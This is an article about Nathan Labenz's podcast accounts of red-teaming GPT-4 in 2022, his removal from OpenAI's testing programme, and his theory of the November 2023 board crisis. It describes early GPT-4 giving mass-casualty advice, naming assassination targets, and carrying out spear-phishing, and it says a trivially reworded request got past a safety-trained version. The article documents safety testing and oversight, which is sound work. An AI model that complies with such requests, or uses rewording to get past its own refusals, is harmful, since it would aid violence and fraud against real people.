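# Nathan Labenz's Cognitive Revolution episodes on the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis

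## The crisis at OpenAI and the podcast that responded to it

On Friday 17 November 2023 the directors of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and gave one sentence of explanation. Within five days Altman had a deal to return, and three of the four directors who had removed him were giving up their seats. In the middle of that week Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur and podcaster, published a story he had withheld for a year. He had tested the GPT-4 model for OpenAI in 2022, taken his worries about it to a director who had not used it, and lost his place in the testing programme. He thought this might help explain why the board had stopped trusting Altman. His account is his own recollection, and he names almost nobody else in it, so readers need to distinguish what he saw from what he inferred, and both from what others have since confirmed.

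### A company under a nonprofit board

OpenAI's founders set out in 2015 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems generally smarter than people. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, written during the crisis, recounts how they chose a legal form. They considered a government project but saw no realistic way to get one. They also considered an ordinary venture-backed start-up but did not want a single profit-making company to control such a technology. So they chose a nonprofit, for which they hoped to raise $1 billion.

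Training large models costs far more than that. In 2019 OpenAI created a subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their profits. According to Fortune (2023), the leadership did not want investors to have an unlimited profit motive. Microsoft pledged $1 billion around the same time and later became the largest investor. The nonprofit's board kept control. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* reports that the board ran the nonprofit, which owned a management company that controlled the business, and that this structure was still in place in September 2025. Microsoft held a minority stake and, in November 2023, had no seat on the board.

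OpenAI's board had six members at the start of November 2023. Three worked at the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were independent directors who held no shares in the company: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Toner and McCauley had worked in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with charitable money and that funded early research into the long-term dangers of AI.

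OpenAI's bylaws allowed a majority of directors to remove any other director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. The board had six members, so the three independent directors needed one of the insiders for a majority, and Sutskever joined them.

### 17 to 22 November 2023

Altman learned of his dismissal on a video call a few minutes before it took effect, at about noon Pacific time on the Friday. In its public announcement, the board wrote that a review had found him "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job (OpenAI, 2023). It gave no example. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. It also removed Brockman as chairman but asked him to stay on as an employee. He resigned within hours, as did three senior researchers.

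Over the weekend, OpenAI's executives ruled out some reasons for Altman's removal but explained little. On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told employees that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. He called it "a breakdown in communication" between Altman and the board. Talks about bringing Altman back began but failed on Sunday. The board then replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming company Twitch. Shear wrote on X that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety, but he did not give the reason.

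On Monday Microsoft announced that it would set up a new AI research division for Altman and Brockman to run. That gave OpenAI's staff another place to work, and 745 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and the two men came back. Sutskever also signed and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal.

The board could hardly resist that pressure. Late on Tuesday 21 November, PBS reported, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return under a new three-member board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, would chair it, joined by the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers and D'Angelo, the only director to stay from the old board. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats, and Altman and Brockman did not regain theirs. Altman's return became official on 29 November, when, as Fortune (2023) reported,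 Microsoft also gained a non-voting observer on the board. In messages to staff that day, Altman and Taylor promised an independent review of the crisis, which the new board later hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct.

The outgoing directors had still not said what Altman had been less than candid about. Labenz offered his story as a partial answer.

### An outside tester with a podcast

Labenz never worked for OpenAI, but Waymark, a company whose software turns text into video advertisements, was a small, early customer, and he was its chief executive until 2022, when he handed over the job to work on AI full time. Rob Wiblin, head of research at the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, introduced him to listeners as a Harvard chemistry graduate who had started several technology products before settling on Waymark. From early 2022 Waymark paid OpenAI a couple of thousand dollars a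 month for a licence that came with an account manager and technical help. Labenz says he soon had more feedback to give than questions to ask, and his reputation for giving feedback got him an early look at GPT-4. OpenAI also featured Waymark on its website, which later gave him a reason to be discreet.

In 2023 Labenz started The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast of interviews with people who build or study AI, with Erik Torenberg as co-host. In a few episodes Torenberg interviews Labenz instead, mainly about the testing of GPT-4.

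Labenz uses the terms "red teaming" and "red team" throughout his discussion of that testing. Red teaming means asking people to probe a model for harmful or unexpected behaviour so that the developer learns of its failures before release. The testers, known as the red team, ask for bomb recipes, racist jokes or help with a fraud, try to talk the model out of any refusal, and report what they get.

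The other term is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. After its initial training, a language model only continues a piece of text. In RLHF, people rate the model's answers, and further training pushes it towards answers that they rate highly. If the raters reward only satisfying the request, the model learns to satisfy harmful requests as readily as harmless ones, and the developer has to train it separately to refuse. Labenz believes OpenAI trained GPT-4-early, the first version it gave to outside testers, in this way. He inferred this from the model's behaviour, since OpenAI told its testers almost nothing about the training.

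### What he said in the spring and what he left out

Regular listeners already knew much of the story by November. A day after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Labenz joined an emergency discussion with the policy podcast ChinaTalk, which went out on his own feed as The Cognitive Revolution's *GPT4*. He said an early version had given practical answers when he asked it how to kill as many people as possible, and he praised OpenAI's months of work since then on restraining the model. On 28 March he gave a much fuller account in The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*. He told Torenberg that the model had suggested assassinations, with names, to a user posing as an opponent of AI. He complained that OpenAI had not told its testers about its safety plans, and mentioned sending reports to people in the programme and to "some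 broader leadership at OpenAI". In May he discussed his red teaming again in the Future of Life Institute's *Nathan Labenz on the Cognitive Revolution, Red Teaming GPT-4* (2023).

In March, Labenz said only that "eventually the program wound down" when describing how his part in the testing ended. That may well be true of the programme, but it is misleading about his own exit. He did not mention a director or say that OpenAI had removed him. He also knew of a flaw that OpenAI had not fixed. The released GPT-4 still complied with one of his old red-team prompts, which instructed it to play a criminal who tricks a chosen victim into giving up personal information, a fraud known as spear phishing. He had hinted on air that such a prompt existed without saying what it did.

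The spring recordings are useful as evidence because they came eight months before the crisis, so Labenz cannot have shaped his description of GPT-4-early, or his complaint about OpenAI's secrecy towards its testers, to fit Altman's dismissal. Labenz said he had not previously told the story of his meeting with the director. He told it about a year after the meeting, in the week when it was most newsworthy. His account may still be true, but it has the least supporting evidence of any part of the story, even though it is the most relevant to the board.

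### Why he waited, and why he stopped waiting

Labenz has given several reasons for his silence. He told Wiblin that there had never been a right moment to tell the whole story, because it would have come across as an attack on OpenAI however carefully he put it. After losing his place on the red team, he had also reasoned that he could always speak later. In late 2022 he considered going to a major news outlet or a member of Congress, but decided to watch what the company did first. Much of what it did over the following year reassured him, which weakened the case for going public.

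The other two reasons concern the spear-phishing prompt. He did not want to teach anyone how to commit a crime, and he did not want to damage his relationship with OpenAI. He was fairly blunt about the second reason on the podcast, saying that he had already experienced some "tit for tat" from the company and that his team at Waymark was proud of its place on OpenAI's website. This commercial interest counts in his favour as a witness, since he stood to lose something by speaking. He also had something to gain, because he ran a podcast with sponsors and the whole technology industry was looking for inside information that week.

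The dismissal changed his thinking about telling his story. With so many people trying to work out what had happened, he expected it to be one contribution among many and OpenAI's staff to take it in good faith. The worry about misuse had also faded, because by then anyone could download versions of Meta's openly released model, Llama 2, that would do the same job without any safeguards. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, Labenz added that he wanted to remind his friends inside the company that their work called for close scrutiny and credible oversight, whatever they now thought of the board.

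### The episode, the essay and the interview

Labenz and Torenberg recorded the November episode at noon Pacific time on Tuesday 21 November, when Shear was still chief executive and hours before Altman's return was announced. The Cognitive Revolution released the 114-minute recording the next day as *Sam Altman Fired from OpenAI* (2023), labelling it "a developing story". The episode listed before it covers language models' ability to generalise and AI regulation, and the one after it is an interview with the head of the software company Vercel.

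Roughly the first hour is narrative. Labenz assumed that his audience had followed the news. He briefly praised self-driving cars and medical AI, as a peace offering to people who want the technology to move faster, and then turned to 2022. The remaining fifty minutes cover the board's possible motives, Microsoft's position, open-source models and regulation. The subtitle, "NEW Insider Context on the Board's Decision", oversells the episode a little. Labenz had spent two months in a testing programme a year earlier, and he wrote in the essay that he had no inside information about why the board acted when it did.

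The essay is the written version, published in the podcast's newsletter during the same days. Labenz asked in the title whether he got Altman fired and answered in the first line, "I don't think so…". He clearly wrote it before the outcome was settled, since he reported about 750 signatures on the staff letter and expected Altman to be restored either at OpenAI or "across the street" at Microsoft. The essay is more openly argumentative than the episode. Labenz criticised the directors for not explaining themselves, asked readers for some sympathy with their mission, and proposed legal protection for red-team members who report concerns.

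Wiblin recorded his interview with Labenz on 27 November, after the crisis had begun to settle, and released the first of two parts in December. He thought Labenz had told the story well in the November episode, so he played an hour of it and then asked follow-up questions. He also warned listeners that Labenz's explanation was in some tension with later reporting on the dispute. The Cognitive Revolution then released this first part on its own feed as *Nathan on The 80,000 Hours Podcast*, with a new introduction by Labenz. Because the interview replays the November narration and the essay retells it in writing, their agreement is not additional evidence for what happened in 2022.

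## Testing GPT-4 in 2022, going to the board and being dropped

### The customer preview

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to the *GPT-4 System Card*, its report on the model's risks, which was published with the model seven months later. Late that August, the company gave a few customers a preview of the model under a code name. The email reached Labenz in bed around midnight, and he got up and tested the model for hours. By 1:11 a.m., Labenz wrote in the essay, he was thinking about universal basic income.

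He began with tasks that earlier models had failed, such as writing a Waymark video script from instructions alone. Then he replayed consultations he had once paid for, with the model as the doctor, lawyer or dentist and himself as the client. In the March 2023 episode of The Cognitive Revolution, he described asking about a lump that a dentist had once stuck behind one of his teeth. The model listed materials it might be and mentioned that dentists harden one of them with ultraviolet light, which he then remembered happening. It also recommended much the same removal procedure another dentist had used. He called the model "human-level, but not human-like" because it matched professionals on routine questions but produced no new science.

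OpenAI then interviewed him as a customer, and he came away puzzled. The staff asked whether the model might be useful in knowledge work, and he answered that he already preferred it to going to the doctor. They said they were unsure about it because earlier models had also looked important to them but had not broken through. He asked whether the company had coached them to play the model down, and they said no. He later explained their doubts by saying that few people at OpenAI used language models heavily in their own work, because earlier ones had not been good enough to help. This is a guess, and the staff may have known more than they showed, since people who interview customers usually ask open questions and keep their own opinions to themselves.

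Labenz asked whether there was a safety review he could join, and OpenAI invited him to the red team's Slack channel.

### The red team

"The red team was not that good of an effort," Labenz said in the narration that 80,000 Hours replayed. He counted about 30 participants, half of them engaged, and thought most had little skill at writing prompts. He had already handed over the running of Waymark, so he could drop everything else. By his account, he worked 80 hours a week for two months, took no pay, and for a while wrote about half the posts in the channel.

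His main complaint was the lack of guidance. In the ChinaTalk discussion on The Cognitive Revolution, he said OpenAI told testers little more than to try whatever interested them and report what they found, especially on safety. When one tester reported no improvement over GPT-3, Labenz was sure the prompt was at fault and posted a better one. He thought OpenAI's staff should have been coaching testers this way. GPT-4 did best when it reasoned through a problem before answering, but many testers wrote prompts that prevented this. OpenAI also told testers not to run benchmarks, the standard sets of scored questions used to compare models. Labenz admits he skirted this rule by entering benchmark questions by hand.

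OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a higher count, of more than 50 outside experts, and names Labenz among them. Both counts can be right, because Labenz was counting the people he could see in the first two months. OpenAI began recruiting in August 2022, and the exercise lasted six months according to Murgia (2023) in *OpenAI's red team*, a Financial Times article based on interviews with more than a dozen testers.

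Murgia's figures support part of his complaint. The testers each spent between 10 and 40 hours over several months, and most of those she interviewed earned about $100 an hour. Labenz, whom she also interviewed, falls well outside that range, because two months of 80-hour weeks come to more than 600 hours. Nobody has confirmed his total, but he already spoke of "hundreds of hours" the day after GPT-4's release.

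Some testers did good work in few hours. The chemist Andrew White, for example, got the model to propose a new nerve agent, which takes knowledge that a generalist lacks. OpenAI had chosen its testers for their experience in fields such as chemistry, law and nuclear risk, which helps explain why many were new to prompting. Many testers also told Murgia that OpenAI had assessed the model's safety rigorously before launch. They were judging a longer period than Labenz saw, and the security specialists among them found that the model's answers became considerably safer during it.

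### Why GPT-4-early complied with anything

OpenAI later confirmed the substance of Labenz's guess about how it had trained the first test version. It described GPT-4-early as "an early version fine-tuned for instruction following" and used it to show the model's risks with minimal safety measures.

If raters score a model only on whether it satisfies the request, the model doesn't learn to treat an attack plan differently from a recipe. OpenAI acknowledged this problem in its technical report, writing that a model may still give advice on committing crimes after RLHF, partly because the instructions to the human raters did not cover such cases.

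OpenAI's remedy was a further round of training. It collected prompts that asked for harmful content and had a copy of GPT-4 use a written rubric to classify each answer, for example as a proper refusal, an evasive refusal, disallowed content or a safe reply. Training then rewarded the model for refusing the harmful requests and answering harmless ones. A model doesn't need this training to be powerful, so a developer can have a very capable model well before it has a controlled one. Labenz wanted people to understand this above all about his two months of testing.

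Earlier models had the same fault. When Labenz went back and asked them how to kill as many people as possible, they also answered, but too superficially to help anyone. GPT-4-early could discuss the question for ten rounds, as a consultant would.

In his most vivid example, he posed as someone worried that AI was moving too fast and asked the model what he could do to slow it down. It first suggested raising awareness and writing articles. He replied, with some agitation, that this was too slow and that he wanted something one person could do with immediate effect. After a few rounds the model recommended targeted assassination, which he says he had not mentioned. When he asked who the targets should be, it gave names and reasons for each.

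OpenAI did not publish that conversation, but it published similar examples. GPT-4-early began listing methods when asked how to kill the most people with one dollar, while the version released in March 2023 refused. GPT-4-early also helped with money laundering and finding unlicensed guns. OpenAI warned that it had picked these examples to illustrate particular dangers, so they do not show how often the model behaved this way.

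One published example appears to conflict with Labenz's claim that the model would do anything. A version that OpenAI labelled "Early GPT-4" was asked where to find cheap cigarettes and declined to help anyone obtain a harmful product. OpenAI included the exchange to show that it had also reduced needless refusals. Labenz remembers three or four test versions in two months, so the label may have covered more than one. Or the early model may have had some inhibitions that he did not encounter.

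### The Safety edition

Late in the project OpenAI gave the testers a version that, it told them, "is expected to refuse" requests in all the unsafe categories. Labenz calls it the Safety edition. He began with his usual question about killing as many people as possible, and the model declined. Then he made a trivial change to the way he put the question, and it answered as freely as before. Everything else he tried of this sort worked too, within minutes. (The essay is less exact here, and has the Safety edition simply failing the question.)

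When he reported the failure, the staff could not reproduce it and asked whether he was sure he was using the new model. He sent them many screenshots. This exchange worried him more than the flaw, which was unremarkable in an early safety measure. He had used no advanced technique to find it, yet the people responsible for the measure had apparently missed it.

OpenAI confirmed that outside experts had access to versions with unfinished safety measures, which fits Labenz's description. It spent several more months improving the early measures he saw, and they were much stronger by release. OpenAI said the released GPT-4 was 82 per cent less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content, but conceded that its safety measures "remain brittle in some cases".

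### The questions OpenAI would not answer

Labenz did not think GPT-4 itself was too dangerous to release. He had tested whether it could act on its own by giving it a goal, a way to run code, and instructions for handing parts of the task to fresh copies of itself. It understood the arrangement at once but had trouble with small errors. Shortly after Queen Elizabeth II died, he asked it whether she was still alive. One copy searched a news page for an exact phrase announcing her death, didn't find it, and reported that she was alive. The copies above it accepted the answer.

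The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that ran more specialised tests for OpenAI, reached the compatible conclusion that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources without human help. Labenz considers that work better than his own. He told OpenAI that he supported the launch because the good would far outweigh the harm, but that the model was nowhere near under control.

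Labenz was worried about GPT-4's successor. It seemed to him that OpenAI released a new generation about every 18 months, and that each gained power faster than the company gained control over it. When he asked about its plans, the staff said that OpenAI would not release GPT-4 in its present form and had no timeline for a launch. They could not share whether it had set conditions that the model must meet first. They said it had a plan in case a more powerful model could not be controlled, but they could not describe it. He stressed that he didn't need to know the training methods or the model's size, and wanted only some reason to believe that control would keep up. They replied politely that this was outside the scope of the programme.

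A company has good reasons to keep such plans from temporary testers, and Labenz accepted in March 2023 that much of the secrecy was justified. But because of the secrecy, he couldn't tell whether OpenAI had a good plan or none, and he told the staff that they were putting him in an uncomfortable position. He felt a duty to tell someone more senior, but didn't yet know whether that person should be inside or outside OpenAI. He recalls that the staff neither encouraged nor forbade this, and told him to do what he had to do.

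Labenz turned to a few friends and contacts in AI safety research, some of them influential, hoping they knew of a plan that would reassure him. They had heard only rumours about GPT-4, and his description of it worried them as well. Nearly all advised him to stay within the chain of command and talk to a member of OpenAI's board, which they said included serious people who would hear him out. One of them put him in touch with a director.

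### The meeting with the director

Labenz met the director, whom he has never named, at the end of his two months, probably in late October or November 2022. He had expected to discuss the model with someone who knew it roughly as well as he did. He says the director had seen a demonstration and heard that the model was strong, but had not used it. He best remembers the director saying, "I'm confident I could get access to it if I wanted to."

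He was astonished, since a small customer like Waymark had already had the model for more than two months. He urged the director to try it in person before relying on anyone's summary, including his own, and to look into the gap between what it could do and how well OpenAI could control it. The director thanked him and promised to investigate. In the essay he blamed both the company's leadership and the director, because he thought a board member should bother to try such a model.

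Labenz said the remark feels "tattooed" on his brain, but warned that he has recalled it so often that the memory may have become "corrupted". The exact words are therefore less reliable than the general point that the director had not used GPT-4, on which his whole reaction depended. No other participant has publicly confirmed the wording or the general point.

### The removal

Soon afterwards, the people running the red team told Labenz on a video call that he had been talking to people outside OpenAI, which was inappropriate, and that his part in the project was over. He answered that he had not gone to the press or posted anything online. He had consulted a few trusted people, who had directed him to the board, and he had warned the team beforehand that he might go over their heads. By his account, they replied that this was between him and God, but that he was still out of the project.

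Labenz later worked out that the person who had reported him was another member of the red team, one of the people he had consulted. He believes this person acted on principle, fearing that any news that such powerful systems were possible would speed up the race to build them. He disagrees with that reasoning.

Labenz says OpenAI gave his conversations with outsiders, which he admits having, as its reason for dropping him, rather than his going to the board. He had described a secret product to several people who had no right to know about it, and many companies would end a tester's access for that. But he had gone to those people because the programme gave him nobody else to ask, and dropping him also removed one of its most active critics.

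Before sending a last message, the director spoke to OpenAI's staff, who, according to the essay, said that Labenz was not to be trusted. In the message, the director thanked Labenz, reported having learned that he was guilty of "indiscretions", and said the director would handle the matter internally from then on. Labenz insists that "indiscretions" was the exact word. He was somewhat reassured by the director's promise to keep pressing for safe practice. The message was written, so he or the director could settle its wording by publishing it.

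OpenAI does not appear to have given its own public account of the removal, so its side comes mostly from Labenz. Staff told him that he had seen a brief, very early stage, when they had not yet used the model much themselves and were still trying out safety measures. After ChatGPT launched in November 2022, he wrote to praise its stronger safeguards, and he later urged the staff to keep testers informed. He argued that a tester who sees alarming behaviour and is not told how it is being addressed may become radicalised. They replied that they had learned a lot from the first round and would do some things differently.

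### What he proposed and what testers have now

In the essay, Labenz made three proposals based on this experience. He wanted governments to establish that companies may not cut off red teams for reporting concerns, and he hoped that testing organisations would write this protection into their contracts in the meantime. He also wanted whistleblower protection specific to AI. Finally, he suggested that companies training models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations should have to let the public red-team the models during training, though they could keep their training techniques secret. A US executive order of October 2023 used the same threshold to require developers to notify the government.

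Open testing of unfinished models would let every competitor learn what had become possible, which is what the tester who reported Labenz feared. Labenz thinks the public's right to know what these systems can do outweighs that drawback.

OpenAI later expanded its own testing, though still only with people it had invited. Between March and June 2024, it gave more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries versions of GPT-4o from different stages of training, according to the *GPT-4o System Card*.

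In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and other outside researchers called on AI developers to promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for testing models in good faith. Such a promise would mainly help people who study released models. It would have helped Labenz less, because he needed OpenAI's invitation to use GPT-4 before its release.

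New laws leave a similar gap. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against employees who report catastrophic risks, but it covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks. An unpaid outsider would not qualify. The European Union's whistleblower directive is broader because it also protects contractors and volunteers, and since August 2026 it has applied to reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act. But Labenz was worried about the next model and had no legal breach to report.

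Testers can at least find advice more easily now. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative* (2025), Labenz interviewed the founder of a nonprofit that supports concerned insiders, and said he would have loved such help in 2022, when he had only his friends to consult. But in The Cognitive Revolution's *AI in the AM*, recorded in August 2026, he cited his own removal and complained that outside evaluators had no contract, no rights and no guarantee that anyone would replace them if a company dropped them.

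## How Labenz explained the board's distrust in November 2023

By November 2023 Labenz largely trusted OpenAI. He had written that August, in a message Wiblin read out in the 80,000 Hours interview, that he could hardly imagine "a much better game board" for the arrival of human-level AI. He thought the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all took the dangers very seriously. So he was not looking for reasons to condemn the company when he tried to explain why the directors had lost faith in Altman.

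### How OpenAI regained his trust

His opinion began to change when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 three months earlier but built ChatGPT on a weaker model, GPT-3.5. Labenz concluded that the company wanted to try out its safeguards on the less capable model first. On launch day he ran his saved red-team prompts through it. Other users were already finding ways round the safeguards, but this took some ingenuity, whereas he had beaten the Safety edition within minutes using almost none. (Only in 2024, Fortune (2024) reported, did Toner reveal that the board had learned of this launch from Twitter.)

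In January 2023 Altman described the worst outcome of AI as "lights out for all of us", and added that it was important to say so. People in AI safety had long wanted to hear that from him. Labenz was also in an unusual position to check Altman's public honesty, because he had tested GPT-4 before its release. After his testing ended and before the model came out, he compared Altman's cryptic remarks about it with what he had seen, and found them mostly accurate.

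OpenAI made two larger promises in July. It set up the Superalignment team to work out within four years how to control AI systems smarter than people, and pledged the team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured. It also joined other developers in voluntary commitments at the White House, including outside testing of their most powerful models before release. Labenz had asked for independent audits in his red-team report, and he thought that after promising outside testing, OpenAI could not drop another tester as it had dropped him. He also learned that Microsoft researchers had studied GPT-4 in depth, and wrote in the essay that he probably would not have worked nearly as hard if he had known.

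Labenz now believed that what had looked like possible negligence in 2022 was serious work, though he would not call it adequate. In its introduction to the interview *Nathan Labenz on the final push for AGI* (2023), 80,000 Hours wrote that he had come to think OpenAI was among the better companies that could be building AGI.

However, much of his evidence consisted of promises. He could test ChatGPT's safeguards himself but could not check how much computing power the Superalignment team received. Fortune later spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said that OpenAI never provided the promised 20 per cent and repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips. A reader quotes that article in the comments on AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's post *OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend* (2023).

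Labenz also never accepted OpenAI's central aim of building AGI. The company had recently put "AGI focus" first among its published values. He called this single-mindedness ideological because nobody yet knew how to control a system that was better than people at everything. He wanted developers to spend some years on models about as strong as GPT-4, or on systems that outperform people only in narrow fields.

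### The fraud request that still worked

It bothered Labenz all year that GPT-4 would carry out a spear-phishing conversation even when his request made the criminal purpose obvious. He had reported this in 2022, in the format OpenAI asked for, and each time OpenAI updated GPT-4 he repeated the test and sent the same email. The staff thanked him, but the model kept complying. In November 2023 a new version, GPT-4 Turbo, refused the blatant request but still complied with a more neutrally worded one. He once asked whether OpenAI could detect such fraud if somebody attempted it on a large scale, and got no answer.

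OpenAI wrote in its GPT-4 system card that it trained its models to refuse malicious cybersecurity requests. It also acknowledged that the model could draft realistic phishing messages when given background on the target. Julian Hazell (2023), in *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models*, independently found that GPT-4 would write such messages, so Labenz had not simply found a prompt that happened to work.

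Labenz had given OpenAI an exact test and kept reminding the company of the result. The test kept failing for a long time, which is fair evidence that a red-team report could lead nowhere. One prompt is a poor measure of a model's overall safety, though, and Labenz could imagine a decent argument for OpenAI's decision to put its effort elsewhere. He offered this case as an example of what could be happening at OpenAI without most of its staff knowing.

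### From the meeting to "not consistently candid"

The Cognitive Revolution's chapter list for the November episode uses the label "speculation" for the part after the narrative. Labenz began that part with the director who had only seen a demonstration of GPT-4 two months after customers started using it. He was very confident that the director would have tried the model if anyone had made clear how much it mattered, so he concluded that nobody had. Labenz wrote that if Altman had failed to make this clear, one could imagine how the board might begin to see him as "not consistently candid".

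Labenz admitted that "not consistently candid" could mean many things, but when he read the phrase in the board's announcement, he thought he had indirectly observed one instance of it. The phrase also seemed to fit Lightcap's message to staff about a breakdown in communication. Labenz pictured directors who felt like outsiders and thought Altman was not telling them which developments needed their attention.

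Labenz supposed that there had been several such lapses, in which Altman played something down or let the directors believe something slightly untrue, "probably without really lying". One lapse would hardly have cost a successful chief executive his job, and Altman could have explained away any one of them, but together they might have convinced the directors that they could not trust what he told them.

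The argument also depends on how much trust the job of leading an AI company requires. Labenz compared the job to President Kennedy's during the Cuban missile crisis, when, as he tells it, Kennedy alone resisted his advisers' calls to attack. If the leader of an AI company might face a decision like that, directors can reasonably remove him over doubts that another company's board would tolerate, even if they don't think he is a bad man. Labenz said that Altman would be high on his list of people to trust with such decisions, but that nobody should have to trust one person, as Altman himself had said.

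Labenz denied causing the dismissal. He said his complaint had at most "planted a seed", and he doubted he was the only person who had raised such a concern.

### How far the story supports the argument

Labenz spoke to one director, but according to the essay's subtitle, "the board" had not tried GPT-4 and was unaware of its weaknesses. That is almost certainly wrong, since Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, were also directors. It is also unclear from the essay whether the director he met was still on the board a year later or voted to remove Altman.

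Even for that one director, there may be a more innocent explanation. A company hiding a product from a director would not demonstrate it to them. The director may have been busy, or may have thought the demonstration was enough. Labenz believes a clearer message would have changed this, but he had met the director only once about the model.

The argument is also weaker if, as Labenz believed, few of OpenAI's staff were yet using language models heavily. In that case, Altman may not have understood GPT-4's importance either, and so may not have been concealing it from the board.

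The story does not show what Altman knew about GPT-4 that autumn or what he told the directors. Labenz was more careful about this in the essay, where he wrote "if he failed to make clear that GPT-4 demanded attention", than in the episode, where he said that this "was clearly not communicated". He also put part of the blame on the director, whose lack of curiosity is not evidence that Altman was less than candid.

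The meeting and what followed are better evidence of how the board got its information. The director investigated Labenz's complaint by asking the staff he was complaining about, and stopped discussing it with him once they had called him untrustworthy. But Labenz had asked the director to look into whether OpenAI could control its next model, and his talking to outsiders had no bearing on that. The director could have checked some of his claims by using GPT-4 for an afternoon, and perhaps did so later. Directors who rely on a company's managers for information, and then for an opinion of the managers' critics, can remain badly informed even if nobody lies to them. This explains the director's ignorance of GPT-4 at least as well as a lack of candour by Altman does.

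Wiblin raised a different difficulty when he warned listeners that almost everyone involved denied that a specific disagreement about safety had caused the dismissal. Labenz recalled that Shear had ruled out only a "specific" disagreement, which left room for a broader one. Several commenters on *Facts from a Weekend* made the same point. But Shear added in the post they were quoting that the board's reasoning was "completely different from that". Labenz, speaking from memory, left this out. His explanation did not really need a broader disagreement about safety, because a board can stop trusting a chief executive who keeps it poorly informed even if it opposes none of his decisions on safety.

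### What might have set off the dismissal

The 2022 meeting could not explain why the board acted on 17 November 2023. Labenz offered several guesses, though he said he hated to speculate.

Labenz thought that two or three directors had wanted a new chief executive for some time but lacked a majority until Sutskever joined them. He suggested that they then hurried because Sutskever might change his mind again, as he soon did. This is the best supported of Labenz's guesses, since the independent directors did need an insider's vote. It also explains why the board had prepared so little for the reaction. Wiblin added that hesitant directors would probably be persuaded if the chief scientist, who understood the technology best, told them Altman had to go.

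Labenz's best guess in the interview was that a research breakthrough had changed Sutskever's mind. Shortly before his dismissal, Altman had said publicly that he had been present for a major advance within the past few weeks, and the press was reporting that employees had written to the board about one. In the essay, Labenz speculated that larger models might have learned to draw insights from a whole body of scientific literature at once, or that models might have become better at reasoning by doing more computation before they answered. He thought a new basic design for language models was even more likely. These were informed guesses, but he had no evidence connecting any of them to Sutskever's vote. Sutskever's later disclosures concerned Altman's behaviour and, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board: Ilya's Testimony* (2025), included a memo accusing Altman of a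 "consistent pattern of lying".

Another possible trigger was DevDay, OpenAI's conference for software developers in early November. OpenAI had previously released models without notice when they were ready, but this time it had set a date in advance, and it presented GPT-4 Turbo as a "preview". Its head of developer relations told Labenz that the model was not quite finished. Labenz thought the release might have shown the directors what Altman would sacrifice to ship on time and ahead of competitors. But OpenAI had openly called the model a preview, so the release would involve a lack of candour only if Altman had told the board something different.

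Labenz also wondered whether the directors had caught Altman raising money for other ventures after telling them he wasn't. In *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board* (2023), published the day after Labenz recorded his episode, Mowshowitz described two such projects. Altman was seeking tens of billions of dollars from Saudi investors for an AI chip company, and he was looking to start another company to make AI devices. This guess would justify the board's wording better than Labenz's others because it involves a false statement to the directors, but he gave no evidence that Altman had made one.

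Mowshowitz gave more weight to a quarrel between Altman and Toner over a research paper she had co-written, which compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with that of its competitor Anthropic. The New York Times reported that Altman had reprimanded her for it. Mowshowitz believed that Altman then tried to remove her from the board, which would have threatened the majority against him. Labenz mentioned the quarrel only briefly and said the newspaper might be right about it.

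### Why the board said so little

Wiblin found the board's silence the most baffling part of the crisis. He thought that if the directors had said they were worried about safety, many people would have listened, including some at OpenAI. If they had another reason, he didn't understand why they wouldn't share it with people inclined to defend them. Labenz said he could more easily guess why they dismissed Altman than why they didn't explain the decision.

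Labenz first suggested that the board members had been too absorbed in OpenAI's internal politics. They had the final say on paper, and they may not have realised that the whole world was watching. But he thought this could explain only about the first day, after which they must have seen the reaction.

Labenz also suggested that the directors may have stayed quiet on legal advice, an idea he credited to the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. In this account, if the directors had asked a lawyer whether they could speak, the lawyer would probably have said no. They should instead have asked what would happen if they spoke, and whether they could live with the consequences. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors* thought the directors had simply followed their lawyers' advice, and called the strategy an absolute disaster.

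Mowshowitz gave the explanation for the board's silence that best fits Labenz's theory. If the directors had lost trust through many small incidents, they had no decisive example to give. People tend to judge a list of ten complaints by the weakest one, so publishing the list might have looked worse than saying nothing. Mowshowitz added that giving details could also have exposed the directors to legal trouble and made a settlement harder. The explanation is plausible, but it makes Labenz's account difficult to test. If no single incident mattered much, almost any lapse in communication could be counted among the causes, including one that no director had in mind in November 2023.

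Labenz also considered whether the directors were keeping quiet about a technical advance to avoid drawing attention to it. If so, they had failed badly, because by the time of the interview people were speculating about little else. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI #12* that the directors felt unable to reveal how much of their information had come from Murati, a reason that emerged later and that neither Labenz nor Wiblin guessed.

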